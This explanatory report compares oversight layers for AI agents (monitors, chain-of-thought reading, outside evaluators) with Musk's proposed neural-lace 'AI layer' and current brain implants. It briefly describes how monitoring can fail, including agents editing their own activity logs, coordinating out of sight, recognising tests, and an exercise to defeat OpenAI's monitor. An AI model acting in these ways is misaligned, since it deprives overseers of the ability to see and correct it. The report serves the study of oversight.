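# AI layers and oversight layers as ways to govern powerful AI

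## Three things called a layer

Companies now build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write and run software and operate other computer systems with only light human supervision. Researchers, companies and governments have proposed many ways to keep such systems under control. Several of these proposals are called "layers", but the word refers to quite different things.

The entrepreneur Elon Musk said in 2016 that the best solution might be "to have an AI layer", by which he meant a device in the brain that would serve as a digital layer above the cortex (Digital Trends, *Elon Musk thinks we should insert 'neural laces' into our brains*, 2016). This layer would add something to the person rather than watch or stop AI systems.

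In writing on AI safety, a layer is more often a check outside the AI. An oversight layer is any system, person or body that watches an AI system from outside and can correct, block or stop it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from what they call the task layer, using a hospital as an example. In the task layer, an AI tool marks suspect regions on a head scan and estimates the probability of a bleed, and a radiologist or emergency doctor decides what to do. The oversight layer contains the senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses, the safety officer who watches for a decline in the tool's performance, any software that flags possible errors for them, and the working time the hospital sets aside for the job. Gaube and colleagues focus on human oversight and treat software as an optional aid. AI companies increasingly have a second AI model do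 the monitoring, because their systems produce more activity than people can read.

This report uses "regulatory overlay" to mean outside checks and legal duties that bind the company building the AI, as distinct from software or supervisors that act on the AI system. METR, a nonprofit research organisation, tests companies' models before release and reviews the companies' own risk assessments. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, does similar testing. Legislators can make some of this compulsory, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management was still voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to turn particular practices into law.

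The two outside checks sometimes overlap, when outsiders examining a developer test its oversight layer. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another research group, had spent three weeks trying to defeat the software OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI systems.

The idea of arranging rules and institutions in layers predates current AI systems. In *A Layered Model for AI Governance*, Gasser and Almeida (2017) borrowed it from the internet, where engineers split a complicated system into levels to limit the number of connections they have to analyse at once. Their model puts three layers between society and AI applications. The technical layer at the bottom covers data and algorithms, with principles such as auditability and fairness. Above it is a layer of ethical principles, which would rule out, for example, an insurance program that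 charges a group of people more because of their age or gender. The social and legal layer at the top covers creating institutions and giving them responsibility for regulation. Gasser and Almeida thought that standards could come first, with national laws following once applications had matured. One reason they wanted such a structure was that a few experts understood the technology while consumers and policymakers did not, and the same gap is behind many later calls for outside evaluators. Their model describes norms and institutions but doesn't include monitoring of running systems. Other authors have since proposed their own layered models; Lawfare mentions one from IBM with layers for computing power, data, models, applications and "observability".

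### Agents, alignment and monitors

An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser, a terminal or other software. A chatbot answers a question and leaves the user to act on the answer. When a bank takes on new clients, an agent might verify identities, pull credit histories and flag compliance risks by itself. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, argues that agents need new methods of detecting failure because they change the environment in which they work.

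The question became pressing in 2026 in large part because agents had spread. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, report that between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for direct action, such as editing files, running code or making financial transactions, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools that agents use. Bengio and colleagues note that tests before release had also become less reliable because models more often recognise a test. By the middle of the year, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus* (2026) put the number of users affected by AI safety incidents in the millions.

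An AI system is aligned if it pursues what the people who build and use it intend. A misaligned system may still complete its task very well, but by a route that nobody authorised. Developers try to align systems through training. An oversight layer is for cases where the training has not fully worked, or where nobody can tell whether it has.

Many current models also write out their reasoning in ordinary language, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text matters to overseers because a plan may appear in it before the model carries it out. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring it can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. However, the chain of thought is text the model produces, not a record of its underlying computation. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI,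 Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, recommends the method but warns that it misses some misbehaviour, as all other known oversight methods do, and that models' reasoning may not stay readable.

A monitor is a program, often itself an AI model, that reads what an agent does and raises an alert or blocks an action. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes a common arrangement inside AI companies. A monitor flags suspicious activity in transcripts of the agents' work, and human reviewers then decide whether the activity is a real concern and how to respond. GovAI calls this monitoring "offline" because it happens after the agent has acted. A monitor can also read each proposed action before the agent executes it, which can prevent harm but slows the agent down.

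### Observe, judge, intervene

In each of the outside checks, a person or system observes an action, judges it against a rule and intervenes if it does not fit. Banks have long checked payments this way. Suppose a customer sends £4,000 at three in the morning to an account she has never paid before. The bank's software registers the amount, recipient and hour, and compares them with her past payments and the bank's fraud rules. The payment does not fit, so the bank holds it until an employee has spoken to her.

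Gaube and colleagues define human oversight in much the same way, as monitoring against a benchmark and then intervening when that benchmark, the law or professional judgment calls for it. The two hospital rows in the table below follow their examples. The interventions in the row on agents come from The Indian Express.

| Check | Observation | Yardstick | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's payment check | Amount, recipient, time | Customer's habits, fraud rules | Hold the payment, call the customer |
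| Monitor on an AI agent | Actions, chain of thought | What the agent may and may not do | Block the action, pause the agent, withdraw its access, pass the case to a person |
| Radiologist checking an AI report | The report on one patient | Medical knowledge | Correct the report |
| Hospital compliance officer | Patient reports | Legal and contractual duties | Require the retraining of the model |
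| Outside evaluator of a developer | The model before release, the company's risk report | The evaluator's own tests and standards | Publish the findings |

The people in these rows work at very different speeds. The radiologist corrects one output before it does harm, while the compliance officer uses accumulated reports to prevent the next harm. The outside evaluator also has less power to intervene than the others, because publishing findings may persuade a company to change course but does not by itself stop a model.

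### Where a check can fail

A monitor that covers only one source of evidence about an AI system misses whatever appears only in another, just as bank software that covers only online transfers misses a forged cheque. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists four places where such evidence can appear: the model's internal activations (the numbers it produces as it computes), its chain of thought, its actions in the world, and the messages that pass between agents. Chetan Arora, a software and cybersecurity specialist at Monash University, told The Indian Express that current monitoring is particularly likely to miss coordination that is visible only across a whole group of agents, and agents that edit their own activity logs. Srikumar and Nguyen also point out that a bank that logged every reasoning step and tool use would face impractical storage and processing bills,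 and that much of the data sits with other companies that do not share it.

Judgment can go wrong even when the observer sees everything. If the bank's rule catches only transfers above £1,000, the thief sends five of £900. Many organisations release agents without any written rule about what they may do. "A monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against," Arora told The Indian Express. The standard reviewers use can also shift. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) summarises an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, a nonprofit, of how AI companies supervise agents that write code. As agent-written code and tests accumulate, reviewers come to treat them as the measure of what is normal, and the tests that should expose an agent's consistent blind spots can end up containing them. Human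 reviewers also tend to accept the explanation an agent gives for its own work.

A monitor's miss rate is the share of harmful cases it passes, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Suppose 100 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent, and the bank's software flags 90 of them along with 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. Its miss rate is 10% and its false-alarm rate is 5%, but about 85% of the payments that reviewers must check are honest. If only ten of the 10,000 payments were fraudulent, the same software would catch nine and raise roughly 500 false alarms. Harmful acts by agents may well be rarer than that, so even a low false-alarm rate can overwhelm reviewers. Srikumar and Nguyen cite cybersecurity teams, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% report burnout.

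A designer can usually lower one rate by letting the other rise. A monitor that flags everything misses nothing and is useless. For this reason the OpenAI paper *Monitoring Monitorability* scores monitors on both at once, by multiplying the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags by the share of harmless cases that it passes:

score = (1 − miss rate) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

The bank's software would score 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.86. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero, and one that flags by coin toss scores 0.25. The score weights both kinds of error equally, which may not suit every use. In a first screen followed by closer checks, a miss does more damage than a false alarm. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* reports that OpenAI has set up its own first screen accordingly.

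Miss rates deserve more suspicion than false-alarm rates. Reviewers can identify a false alarm by investigating it, but a missed case produces no alert, so counting misses requires knowing the right answers from another source. GovAI explains that companies get round this by building artificial transcripts that contain harmful actions and counting how many the monitor catches. The resulting figure holds for attacks that resemble the artificial ones. For systems in live use, *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026) reports the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's conclusion that reliable data on the right answers is often unavailable at scale and that no validated monitoring method exists.

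Lastly, a correct alert achieves nothing unless useful action follows. A bank that detects fraud on Monday cannot stop a payment that left on Sunday. How much a delay matters depends on what the agent can do, and Partnership on AI ties the need for real-time detection to an action's stakes and whether it can be reversed. Delay matters more when an agent publishes a password than when it deletes a draft that has a copy. Gaube and colleagues hold that overseers must also understand when to intervene and have enough control to do so. They see the greatest danger in making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it, because this creates an illusion of control. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers checked who has the power to intervene according to the published safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They found no named person or team with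 the authority to pause or restrict a model, Help Net Security reports. One named role could approve a model for temporary use before an audit was complete, but the documents named no role that could then withdraw it. People inside the companies may still hold these powers without being identified publicly.

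## What Musk meant by an AI layer

Musk proposed joining people and AI systems, whereas an oversight layer keeps them apart and has one check the other. He made the proposal on 1 June 2016, when the journalists Kara Swisher and Walt Mossberg interviewed him on stage at the Code Conference, an annual meeting of technology executives organised by the news site Recode. He had been warning about AI since 2014, and had called it "our biggest existential threat" in front of students from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In December 2015, according to Digital Trends, he had also co-founded OpenAI, then a nonprofit, to spread the technology more widely.

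### The house cat and the neural lace

In a passage quoted in Ricker's *Elon Musk*, a report for The Verge, Musk worried that day that people would fall behind AI "by a lot" if it advanced at any rate at all. Even in what he called the benign case, they would be so far below AI in intelligence that they would be "like a house cat". A house cat may be well cared for, but its owner decides when it eats and whether it goes out. The remark was therefore about people losing the power to decide, which could happen even if AI systems did them no harm.

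Musk described the human brain as two layers that already work well together, the limbic system and the cortex. The limbic system is a group of structures deep in the brain that help produce emotions and appetites. The cortex is the folded outer part that people use for language, planning and reasoning. The AI layer would be a third, digital layer, working with the rest of the person as the cortex works with the limbic system.

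He also argued that people are already cyborgs, because they have a partial digital version of themselves online, in their emails and social media, and a phone that gives them more power than the US president had twenty years earlier. They are limited by how fast information passes between the brain and this digital self, particularly outwards. A person can take in a photograph at a glance but needs minutes to describe it, because speaking and typing are slow. Musk called this being "output bound". He said that with a fast enough connection "you're no longer a house cat", according to Musk Wiki's *Code Conference (2016)*, a page on a fan site that collects his statements.

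Musk called the device a "neural lace". ScienceAlert traces the term to the science-fiction novelist Iain M. Banks and describes the lace as a mesh that grows into the brain. Researchers had injected a mesh of electronics into the brains of mice in 2015, though one of them, Charles Lieber of Harvard University, cautioned that "we have to walk before we can run". Mossberg objected that fitting such a device in a person sounded like dangerous surgery. Musk replied that surgery might not be necessary. According to Inverse, he said that blood vessels already lead to neurons because neurons use a lot of energy, so a doctor might inject the lace into the jugular vein and let it travel from there. In Trusted Reviews' version of his remarks, he said that somebody had to build it and that he probably should if nobody else did. Three days later he wrote on Twitter that a neural lace was "the thing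 that really matters for humanity to achieve symbiosis with machines".

Press reports word Musk's proposal differently. Digital Trends and Trusted Reviews quote Musk as saying that the solution that seems "maybe the best one" is "to have an AI layer". ScienceAlert and Teslarati's *Elon Musk reveals details on Neuralink brain-computer with human housecat prevention plan* quote him as saying that "one of the solutions" that seems maybe the best is "to add an AI layer". Recode published a video but no transcript, according to Musk Wiki, so the printed versions depend on what each reporter heard. The difference between "have" and "add" is minor, but "one of the solutions" matters more because it leaves room for other answers to AI risk.

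### The argument step by step

Musk gave his reasons in pieces during the conversation. The following argument puts them in order and fills in the missing steps.

1. AI will become far more intelligent than people. Musk said this in 2016.
2. People who stay separate from a far more intelligent AI will lose their say in what happens. Musk illustrated this with the house cat, but the general rule has to be supplied.
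3. People already extend themselves with phones, computers and online accounts. Musk said this.
4. The slow connection between the brain and these devices is what holds people back. Musk said this too, and singled out output.
5. Engineers can build a connection that is fast enough. Musk treated this as a condition, with the words "if we can figure out how".
6. Over a fast connection, the digital layer would act on its owner's wishes. Musk said only that the layer could work "symbiotically" with the person. The claim about whose wishes prevail has to be supplied.
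7. AI systems with no person attached would not overtake the people who have the layer. Musk did not say this, but the argument needs it, because companies could go on building separate systems.

The conclusion is that people with a digital layer would keep their say, or in Musk's terms would no longer be house cats.

At the World Government Summit in Dubai in February 2017, Musk said that computers can communicate at "a trillion bits per second", while a person typing on a phone manages only about ten, according to HotHardware's *Elon Musk Wants Humans To Embrace Cybernetic Borg Implants*. At those rates, a person would need about 3,000 years to type what a computer sends in one second. Dezeen reports that he also said merging more closely with machines was "mostly about the bandwidth", meaning the speed of the link between the brain and a person's digital self.

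In Dubai he also made a larger claim than he had at the Code Conference, saying that a fast interface to the brain "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem". The control problem is how people can keep control of AI systems more capable than themselves. He seems to have used "the usefulness problem" to mean the question of what people would still be needed for.

A faster connection between a person and an AI would not by itself solve the control problem. The person could give more orders, but they would achieve something only if the AI already obeyed, and the AI could use the same connection to instruct the person. Musk thought the person would direct the AI because of his comparison with the brain.

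### Which layer would set the goals

In a 2018 conversation excerpted in organism.earth's *Elon Musk*, Musk said that the limbic system is mostly in charge of people, though they may believe the thinking part of them is. He said the cortex puts most of its computing power into keeping the limbic system happy.

Suppose a man is hungry. On Musk's account, his limbic system produces the hunger, and his cortex works out that there are eggs in the fridge and how to cook them. The cortex does the harder computation, but the hunger sets its goal. An added digital layer might find a recipe that uses everything in the fridge, or order what is missing, but the goal would still come from the man's hunger. Musk described the same order in his 2019 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Musk Wiki summarises his view there as a smart cortex in service to a "dumb" limbic system, with a digital "tertiary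 layer" (a third layer) still to come.

This idea probably appealed to Musk as an answer to AI risk because anyone controlling a very intelligent AI system has to do so with less intelligence than the system has. If he is right about the brain, a less intelligent part already directs a more intelligent one in every person. He attributed this to the connection between the two parts. The cortex and the limbic system "seem to work together pretty well" and have good bandwidth, he said in remarks quoted by Big Think, whereas people's bandwidth to the digital layer is weak. With a better link, he said, AI would be "tied to our consciousness". That is about as close as he came to stating the sixth step in the list above.

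The limbic system influences the cortex by producing wants, which the cortex acts on. This has little in common with an oversight layer, which would check the cortex's plans against a rule and block the bad ones. A person with a digital layer that worked like the limbic system would have no alert and no separate switch to press if the layer began to pursue something else.

The comparison also assumes that the digital layer would work for the person. The cortex and the limbic system develop together in one body, and neither survives without the other, but a company would build and train the digital layer separately. Its behaviour would therefore depend on how well that training had gone, which is the same alignment problem that other AI systems have. The cortex also sometimes overrules the limbic system, as when a dieter turns down a slice of cake. By the same logic, a digital layer might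 sometimes overrule its owner, perhaps for reasons the owner could not follow.

### Neuralink and the tertiary layer

By the spring of 2017 Musk had a company for the project, Neuralink. It would explore neural lace technology, according to BioEdge's *Elon Musk wants us all to become cyborgs*, which relied on reporting by The Wall Street Journal. The company set out to make a brain-computer interface, a device that links the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it. Musk explained his plans to Tim Urban, who published a long account of the company on his blog, Wait But Why, in April 2017. Citing that interview, Fortune (2017) reported that Musk expected to have a commercial product in about four years. He had competitors from the start. The entrepreneur Bryan Johnson had put $100 million into Kernel, a company that aimed to combine human and machine intelligence,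 and Facebook was working on its own interface.

After Neuralink was founded, Musk talked more about who would have the technology. In an interview reported in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said the company's purpose was a "democratization of intelligence", so that governments and large corporations would not hold a monopoly on intelligence in purely digital form. In the remarks that Big Think quotes, he warned that if only a small group had such abilities, its members could become "dictators". OpenAI's original aim of spreading AI widely came from a similar concern. The argument therefore also requires that most people who want the layer can get it, because those without it would lose their say to the people who had it as well as to the AI.

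Musk's use of "layer" also changed slightly. In 2016 he described the digital layer as something people still had to acquire. In the Axios interview he said that phones, computers and watches already form "a tertiary layer on your cognition", so Neuralink's purpose was to speed up an existing connection. By this definition, almost everyone with a phone already has a slow AI layer, and it is unclear how much a faster one would change. Musk expected the full version to take about a decade and named treating spinal cord injuries as an immediate use.

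Musk was not always confident about the result. In the 2018 conversation, according to organism.earth, he described people as "the biological bootloader for AI". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system and then has no further role. His best case was that people "effectively merge with AI", with the AI as their third layer of thought. *Wiring the Brain for AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes him making a more modest claim. Even benign AI will leave people behind, he said, but a fast interface would give them "the option to go along for the ride". People could have that option without any control over the AI, so it falls well short of solving the control problem.

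Fridman introduced *Elon Musk*, a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, by describing the long-term goal as expanding the brain's capacity through two-way communication with computers, the internet and AI systems. According to Musk Wiki, Musk repeated his case for an outside regulator of AI in the same interview, so he evidently did not think a brain layer would make one unnecessary.

### Musk's position in 2026

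In two long interviews in 2026, Musk answered questions about losing control of AI by talking about the AI's values, not about a layer in the brain. Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, conducted the first, *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), which came out in July. When she asked whether he would sell humanoid robots or keep control of them and sell what they produced, he replied that it would be "an exercise in vanity" to think that he would be controlling an AI vastly smarter than himself. That answer was only about himself, but when Beddoes asked whether people in general would still be in control in ten years, he said it was "unlikely". He said the gap in intelligence between AI and people would be far wider than the gap between people and chimpanzees, and that nobody would expect chimpanzees to be in charge.

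The 2016 argument lacked this general rule, which fits poorly with what Musk had said about the limbic system. In 2018 he described a less intelligent part of the brain being in charge of a more intelligent one, but in 2026 he found it hard to imagine the less intelligent side being in charge. Both can be true if control depends on the connection, because the limbic system has a fast link to the cortex and chimpanzees have no link to human brains. In July, Musk said that people should try to make sure that AI has good values and cares about humanity, and that the most important thing for safety was for it to be "maximally truth-seeking" and curious. He did not draw the distinction about connection or offer the brain layer as a solution.

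He also seemed to mind the prospect of becoming a pet much less than in 2016, when he said he did not love the idea of being a house cat. When Beddoes reminded him of an old remark that people would be pet Labradors at best, he answered that "Labradors are pretty happy creatures". He recommended the Culture novels of Iain M. Banks, who gave the neural lace its name, as a picture of the future. Beddoes objected that the humans in those books have very little agency compared with the machine "Minds", and Musk replied that they have it "in their small way".

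Musk still thought the technology was dangerous. When Beddoes pointed out that he had once put the chance of robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%, he replied that the risk was "not zero". According to a summary published with *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a transcript of a ten-minute clip from the interview, he stood by the figure, but in the exchange itself he neither repeated nor withdrew it. He saw no way to stop AI and thought his own efforts, including founding OpenAI, had ended up accelerating it. His philosophy was now "Let's enjoy the ride". In 2016 Ricker had summed up the neural lace with the saying "if you can't beat them, join them". Musk used the same saying in 2026, but by joining he now meant building AI himself. For the near term, he suggested that rival companies test each other's models before release, with governments stepping in as a last resort.

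The second interview, with Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson, was released on 20 October 2026 on the podcast The Builders. Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese translation of selected passages, opens with a summary of Musk's position. According to the summary, he thinks that keeping humans in control of everything is not workable as engineering, and that a superintelligent AI would treat humans much as humans treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without ruling them. Musk told Isaacson that nobody can halt the AI race alone, but that someone who takes part in it may be able to correct its course.

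He also argued that truthfulness is very important because training a model to accept two contradictory statements as true pushes it towards a kind of madness. His example was HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL had orders to bring the crew to their destination and to hide the purpose of the mission from them, and it planned to satisfy both by delivering them dead. Curiosity is supposed to protect people because, according to Huxiu's summary, an AI that wants to understand the universe would regard human civilisation as a valuable specimen worth preserving. Both ideas concern how developers train the AI and require no change to the human brain.

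None of this is a retraction. Beddoes did not ask about Neuralink when discussing the risks of AI with Musk, and Huxiu published only part of the conversation with Isaacson. Musk Wiki lists statements on merging with AI from as late as 2024. But in July and October 2026, when discussing how people might fare under a far more intelligent AI, Musk relied on the AI wanting them to do well.

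## Whether a brain interface would reduce the risk

While Musk talked about the values of AI in 2026, Neuralink kept developing the implant he had once proposed as a safeguard. By November, one participant in its trials was using the implant to give orders to an AI agent. A working implant supports Musk's argument only if it carries far more information than hands and voices already do, and if the extra speed gives people more say over what AI systems do.

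### From neural signal to command

Neuralink's trials enrol people who are paralysed or have lost their speech. Suppose a man who cannot move his arms wants to open an email.

1. He tries to move his hand to the right. Neurons in his motor cortex, the area that controls movement, fire much as they would for a real movement, although the signal never reaches his muscles.
2. Electrodes close to those neurons pick up the electrical activity. Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, which a surgical robot inserts, according to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*.
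3. The implant, which sits in the skull, sends the data wirelessly to a computer or phone.
4. A program called a decoder estimates which movement the pattern stands for. It learned this during calibration, when the man attempted known movements and the program recorded the activity that went with each.
5. The cursor moves to the right. The man watches it and adjusts his next attempt if it has gone too far.

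After a few minutes, participants stop thinking about the hand and simply want the cursor to go somewhere, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a summary of the company's own publications.

The signal changes from day to day. Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) explains that the position of the electrodes and the state of the body both affect the recording, so a decoder gradually becomes less accurate. Participants used to spend about 55 minutes a week recalibrating. In October 2026 Neuralink reported that it had trained new software on more than 50,000 hours of its participants' brain activity, most of it not labelled with what the user was trying to do. The software finds patterns that recur throughout the recordings and uses them to give the decoder a steadier signal. Some participants now need ten minutes of calibration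 a week rather than ten minutes a day, and in one experiment a decoder still worked about 20 months after its calibration.

Speech implants follow the same steps, but the user tries to speak rather than move a hand. UC Davis Health (2026) describes Casey Harrell, a 47-year-old man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. In an academic trial called BrainGate2, a surgeon placed 256 electrodes in the brain region that coordinates speech. Over nearly two years, Harrell used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours and produced close to two million words, at an average of 56 words a minute. Paradromics, which makes a competing implant, cites the trial's paper in *Nature Medicine* in its blog post *Preclinical Research and Neural Signal Stability* and reports that the decoder got over 99% of the words right.

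Engineers compare devices by how many bits of information they carry per second. Choosing one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits. If the user has to click one particular square in a grid of 1,024, each correct click carries log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, so one correct click per second gives 10 bits per second. Wrong clicks reduce the score.

### Where the devices stand in late 2026

Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, received his implant in January 2024. The company had 21 participants two years later and more than 30 by 25 November 2026. That day it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial in people with ALS. A pivotal trial is the main test of safety and effectiveness before a company asks to sell a device. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) notes that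 Neuralink did not say how many people would take part. At the end of October, no health authority had approved any of its devices for general use, according to Tesla Mag.

Participants have played chess, operated design software and typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. One of them fed himself with a robotic arm. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* reports that Arbaugh reached 9.51 bits per second in June 2024, 133 days after his surgery, with only about 15% of his electrodes active. The company's record later rose to 10.39 and then, in October 2026, to 11.32. Neuralink says that an able-bodied person with a mouse manages 8 to 10, and Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) repeats that figure. These numbers all come from Neuralink, and Chip.pl warns that laboratories use different tasks and formulas, so they are weak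 evidence of which implant is best.

The AI agent is Grok, made by another of Musk's companies. According to Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026), Neuralink's engineers visited a participant in its speech trial at home and connected his implant to Grok, which can then carry out tasks on a computer. He also phoned his wife using a synthetic voice. The company tried these features with one person and has published no figures on their speed or accuracy. The Grok connection is probably the closest anyone has come to an AI layer in Musk's sense, but Grok receives instructions from the implant just as it would from a keyboard, so the man can now instruct an AI in a way that most people already could.

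Synchron, a competitor, threads its implant through the blood vessels, much as Musk suggested in 2016. Six people with paralysis took part in its COMMAND trial. Healio's *No serious adverse events reported with Synchron brain-computer interface at 12 months* (2024) reports that none had a serious problem from the device within a year. The participants could move a cursor and click, according to Fierce Biotech's *Synchron's brain-computer interface clears year-long safety study*.

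Paradromics claims a much higher rate in *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface* (Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues, 2025). The result comes from a preclinical benchmark, meaning a test that did not involve patients. The company cautions that results on this benchmark "cannot be expected to generalize directly to other applications". The benchmark measures how much information the hardware and decoder can extract from neural activity, not how much a person can deliberately send.

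| Device | Tested with | Use | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink N1 | More than 30 people | Cursor, typing, robotic arm, speech | 11.32 bits per second (record) |
| BrainGate2 speech implant | Casey Harrell, at home | Speech | 56 words per minute (average) |
| Synchron Stentrode | Six people in COMMAND | Pointing and clicking | About 1 bit per second (Paradromics' estimate for implants in blood vessels) |
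| Paradromics Connexus | Preclinical benchmark | None in this test | More than 200 bits per second |

All of these devices carry information out of the brain, while sending information in is at an earlier stage. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) lists several uses of electrical stimulation that have worked in people. Stimulating the cortex to create a sense of touch improved a user's control of a robotic arm, and other devices interrupt epileptic seizures or adjust the abnormal rhythms of Parkinson's disease. Neuralink's Blindsight implant, which is meant to give blind people some vision, was still waiting for regulatory approval in January 2026, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants* (2026).

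These devices supply a sensation or correct a rhythm, which is very different from supplying a fact or an argument. Jiang doubts that an implant could install a physical skill. A pianist's ability depends on the shape of her hands, the strength of her muscles and years of correcting errors by ear, so copying the activity of her cortex into someone else would not make that person a pianist. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could write factual knowledge into the brain.

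### Whether people have more to send

In a 2024 conversation, published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, Musk predicted that brain interfaces would reach 100 and then 1,000 bits per second, and said that in five years "we might be at a megabit". A megabit per second is about 88,000 times the current record, and that speed would be useful only if people had that much to communicate.

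According to Jiang's account, Zheng and Meister surveyed typing, movement, perception and memory in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (*Neuron*, 2025) and found that people do all of them at roughly 10 bits per second. This rate measures how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person removes each second. In typing, pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder or blinking between two keys does not.

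The estimate for typing multiplies the typist's speed by the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable each character is. A fast typist who produces 120 words a minute, at five characters a word, types ten characters a second. English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter, so the estimate assumes that each character carries about one bit.

10 characters per second × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

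On the same assumptions, Harrell's 56 words a minute come to just under 5 bits per second. That is less than half of Neuralink's cursor record, although he can hold a conversation at that speed.

Behaviour can be very complicated even when a person makes choices slowly. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few decisions a second, such as which face to turn. Each turn also requires dozens of small finger adjustments, but these follow from the decision and are not further choices. Jiang concludes that more electrodes can make an interface more accurate and reliable without much changing the pace of the person's choices. Zheng and Meister remarked, half in jest, that typing through a Neuralink with a huge number of electrodes might end up about as fast as a phone call.

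Neuralink's own numbers weakly support this view. Arbaugh reached 84% of the current record rate with about 150 of his electrodes, or 15%, active. The record holder presumably had many more working electrodes, but the gain was small. However, the two users also differed in practice and software, and the cursor task may itself limit the rate.

The estimate also gives reason to reconsider Musk's 2017 comparison of a computer's trillion bits per second with a person's ten. The computer's figure counts every bit in a file, however trivial, while the person's counts only choices that make a difference. For example, a video of a man nodding in reply to a yes-or-no question takes up millions of bits, though his answer is only one bit.

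Zheng and Meister's measurements all come from people using their hands, eyes and voices, so they cannot exclude a faster stream of plans that stays inside the brain. Jiang accepts that the size of any such stream still has to be measured, but gives a reason to expect a modest one. Mammals' brains grew several thousandfold in volume as they evolved, while the frequencies of their main rhythms hardly changed, perhaps because muscles still moved at about the same speed. A brain that evolved to run a body would have had little use for plans arriving thousands of times faster than the body could act on them. This argument rests on plausibility, and an experiment with a good enough implant could overturn it.

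Paradromics replies that the brain handles far more than 10 bits per second outside conscious decisions, and says coordinating the joints requires 465 bits per second. Zheng and Meister themselves distinguish an "outer brain" that deals with the senses and muscles from an "inner brain" that makes choices. The reply is a good reason to build a faster implant for someone who wants to move a robotic hand naturally. It supports Musk's argument less, because keeping control of AI depends on choices, which the slower inner brain makes.

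The slow link may also matter less than Musk thought. People who share a language and a situation can convey a great deal in few words, and an AI system with information about its user's circumstances can do a lot in response to a short order. At 10 bits per second, a minute is enough to pick one instruction out of 2⁶⁰⁰, a number with 181 digits. The owner of a factory can order its closure in three words, but finding out whether she should takes time, and a faster output channel would not shorten it.

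### Reading what agents write

To keep control of AI systems, people also have to find out what the systems are doing. Musk said in 2016 that people are limited mainly by how fast they can output information, but supervision depends more on how fast they can take it in.

If a company runs 1,000 agents that each write 50 tokens a second, together they write 50,000 tokens a second. A token is a short piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. A person who reads 250 words a minute takes in about 5.5 tokens a second, so the agents write roughly 9,000 times faster than she reads. If an implant let her read a hundred times faster with full understanding, the agents would still write about 90 times faster than she reads.

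50,000 ÷ (5.5 × 100) ≈ 90

The agents still outpace her by a factor of about 90. She could now follow 11 agents, whereas before she could not keep up with one. The company could double the number of agents in an afternoon, but doubling her reading speed again would require better implants and perhaps another operation.

Even the hundredfold gain is generous. The eye already takes in a whole page at a glance, but the reader still needs a minute or two to understand it. An implant that delivered the page straight to the visual cortex would not shorten that time. To do so, it would have to help with the understanding itself, which no current device does.

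A supervisor does not need to read everything. A manager of 1,000 employees relies on summaries, samples and complaints instead of following every conversation. The same approach can work with AI agents, but somebody or something has to choose what reaches the supervisor, and reading faster would not protect the supervisor from a dishonest or careless summary. Making that choice is a job for an oversight layer, which people can build without a brain interface. A supervisor may also read an agent's work in full and still be unable to tell whether it is right.

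### Who steers whom

An AI layer might guide the person instead of being guided by them. Existing implants already have a mild version of this problem, because their decoders guess what the user intends. Neuralink has tested a cursor that jumps to the target the software predicts the user wants. Speech decoders can predict the next word and correct errors before the user sees them. These guesses save time and are usually welcome, but each one replaces a small action by the user.

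The risk grows as implants read more of the brain. Jiang points out that a word may be active in the language system when it is only one of several candidates, and that a person may prepare a movement and then cancel it. A sensitive enough implant could pick up both. Suppose a woman reads an insulting message and thinks of a furious reply, then decides against it. With a keyboard, she would simply not type the reply, but an AI layer that acted on everything it could decode might already have sent it.

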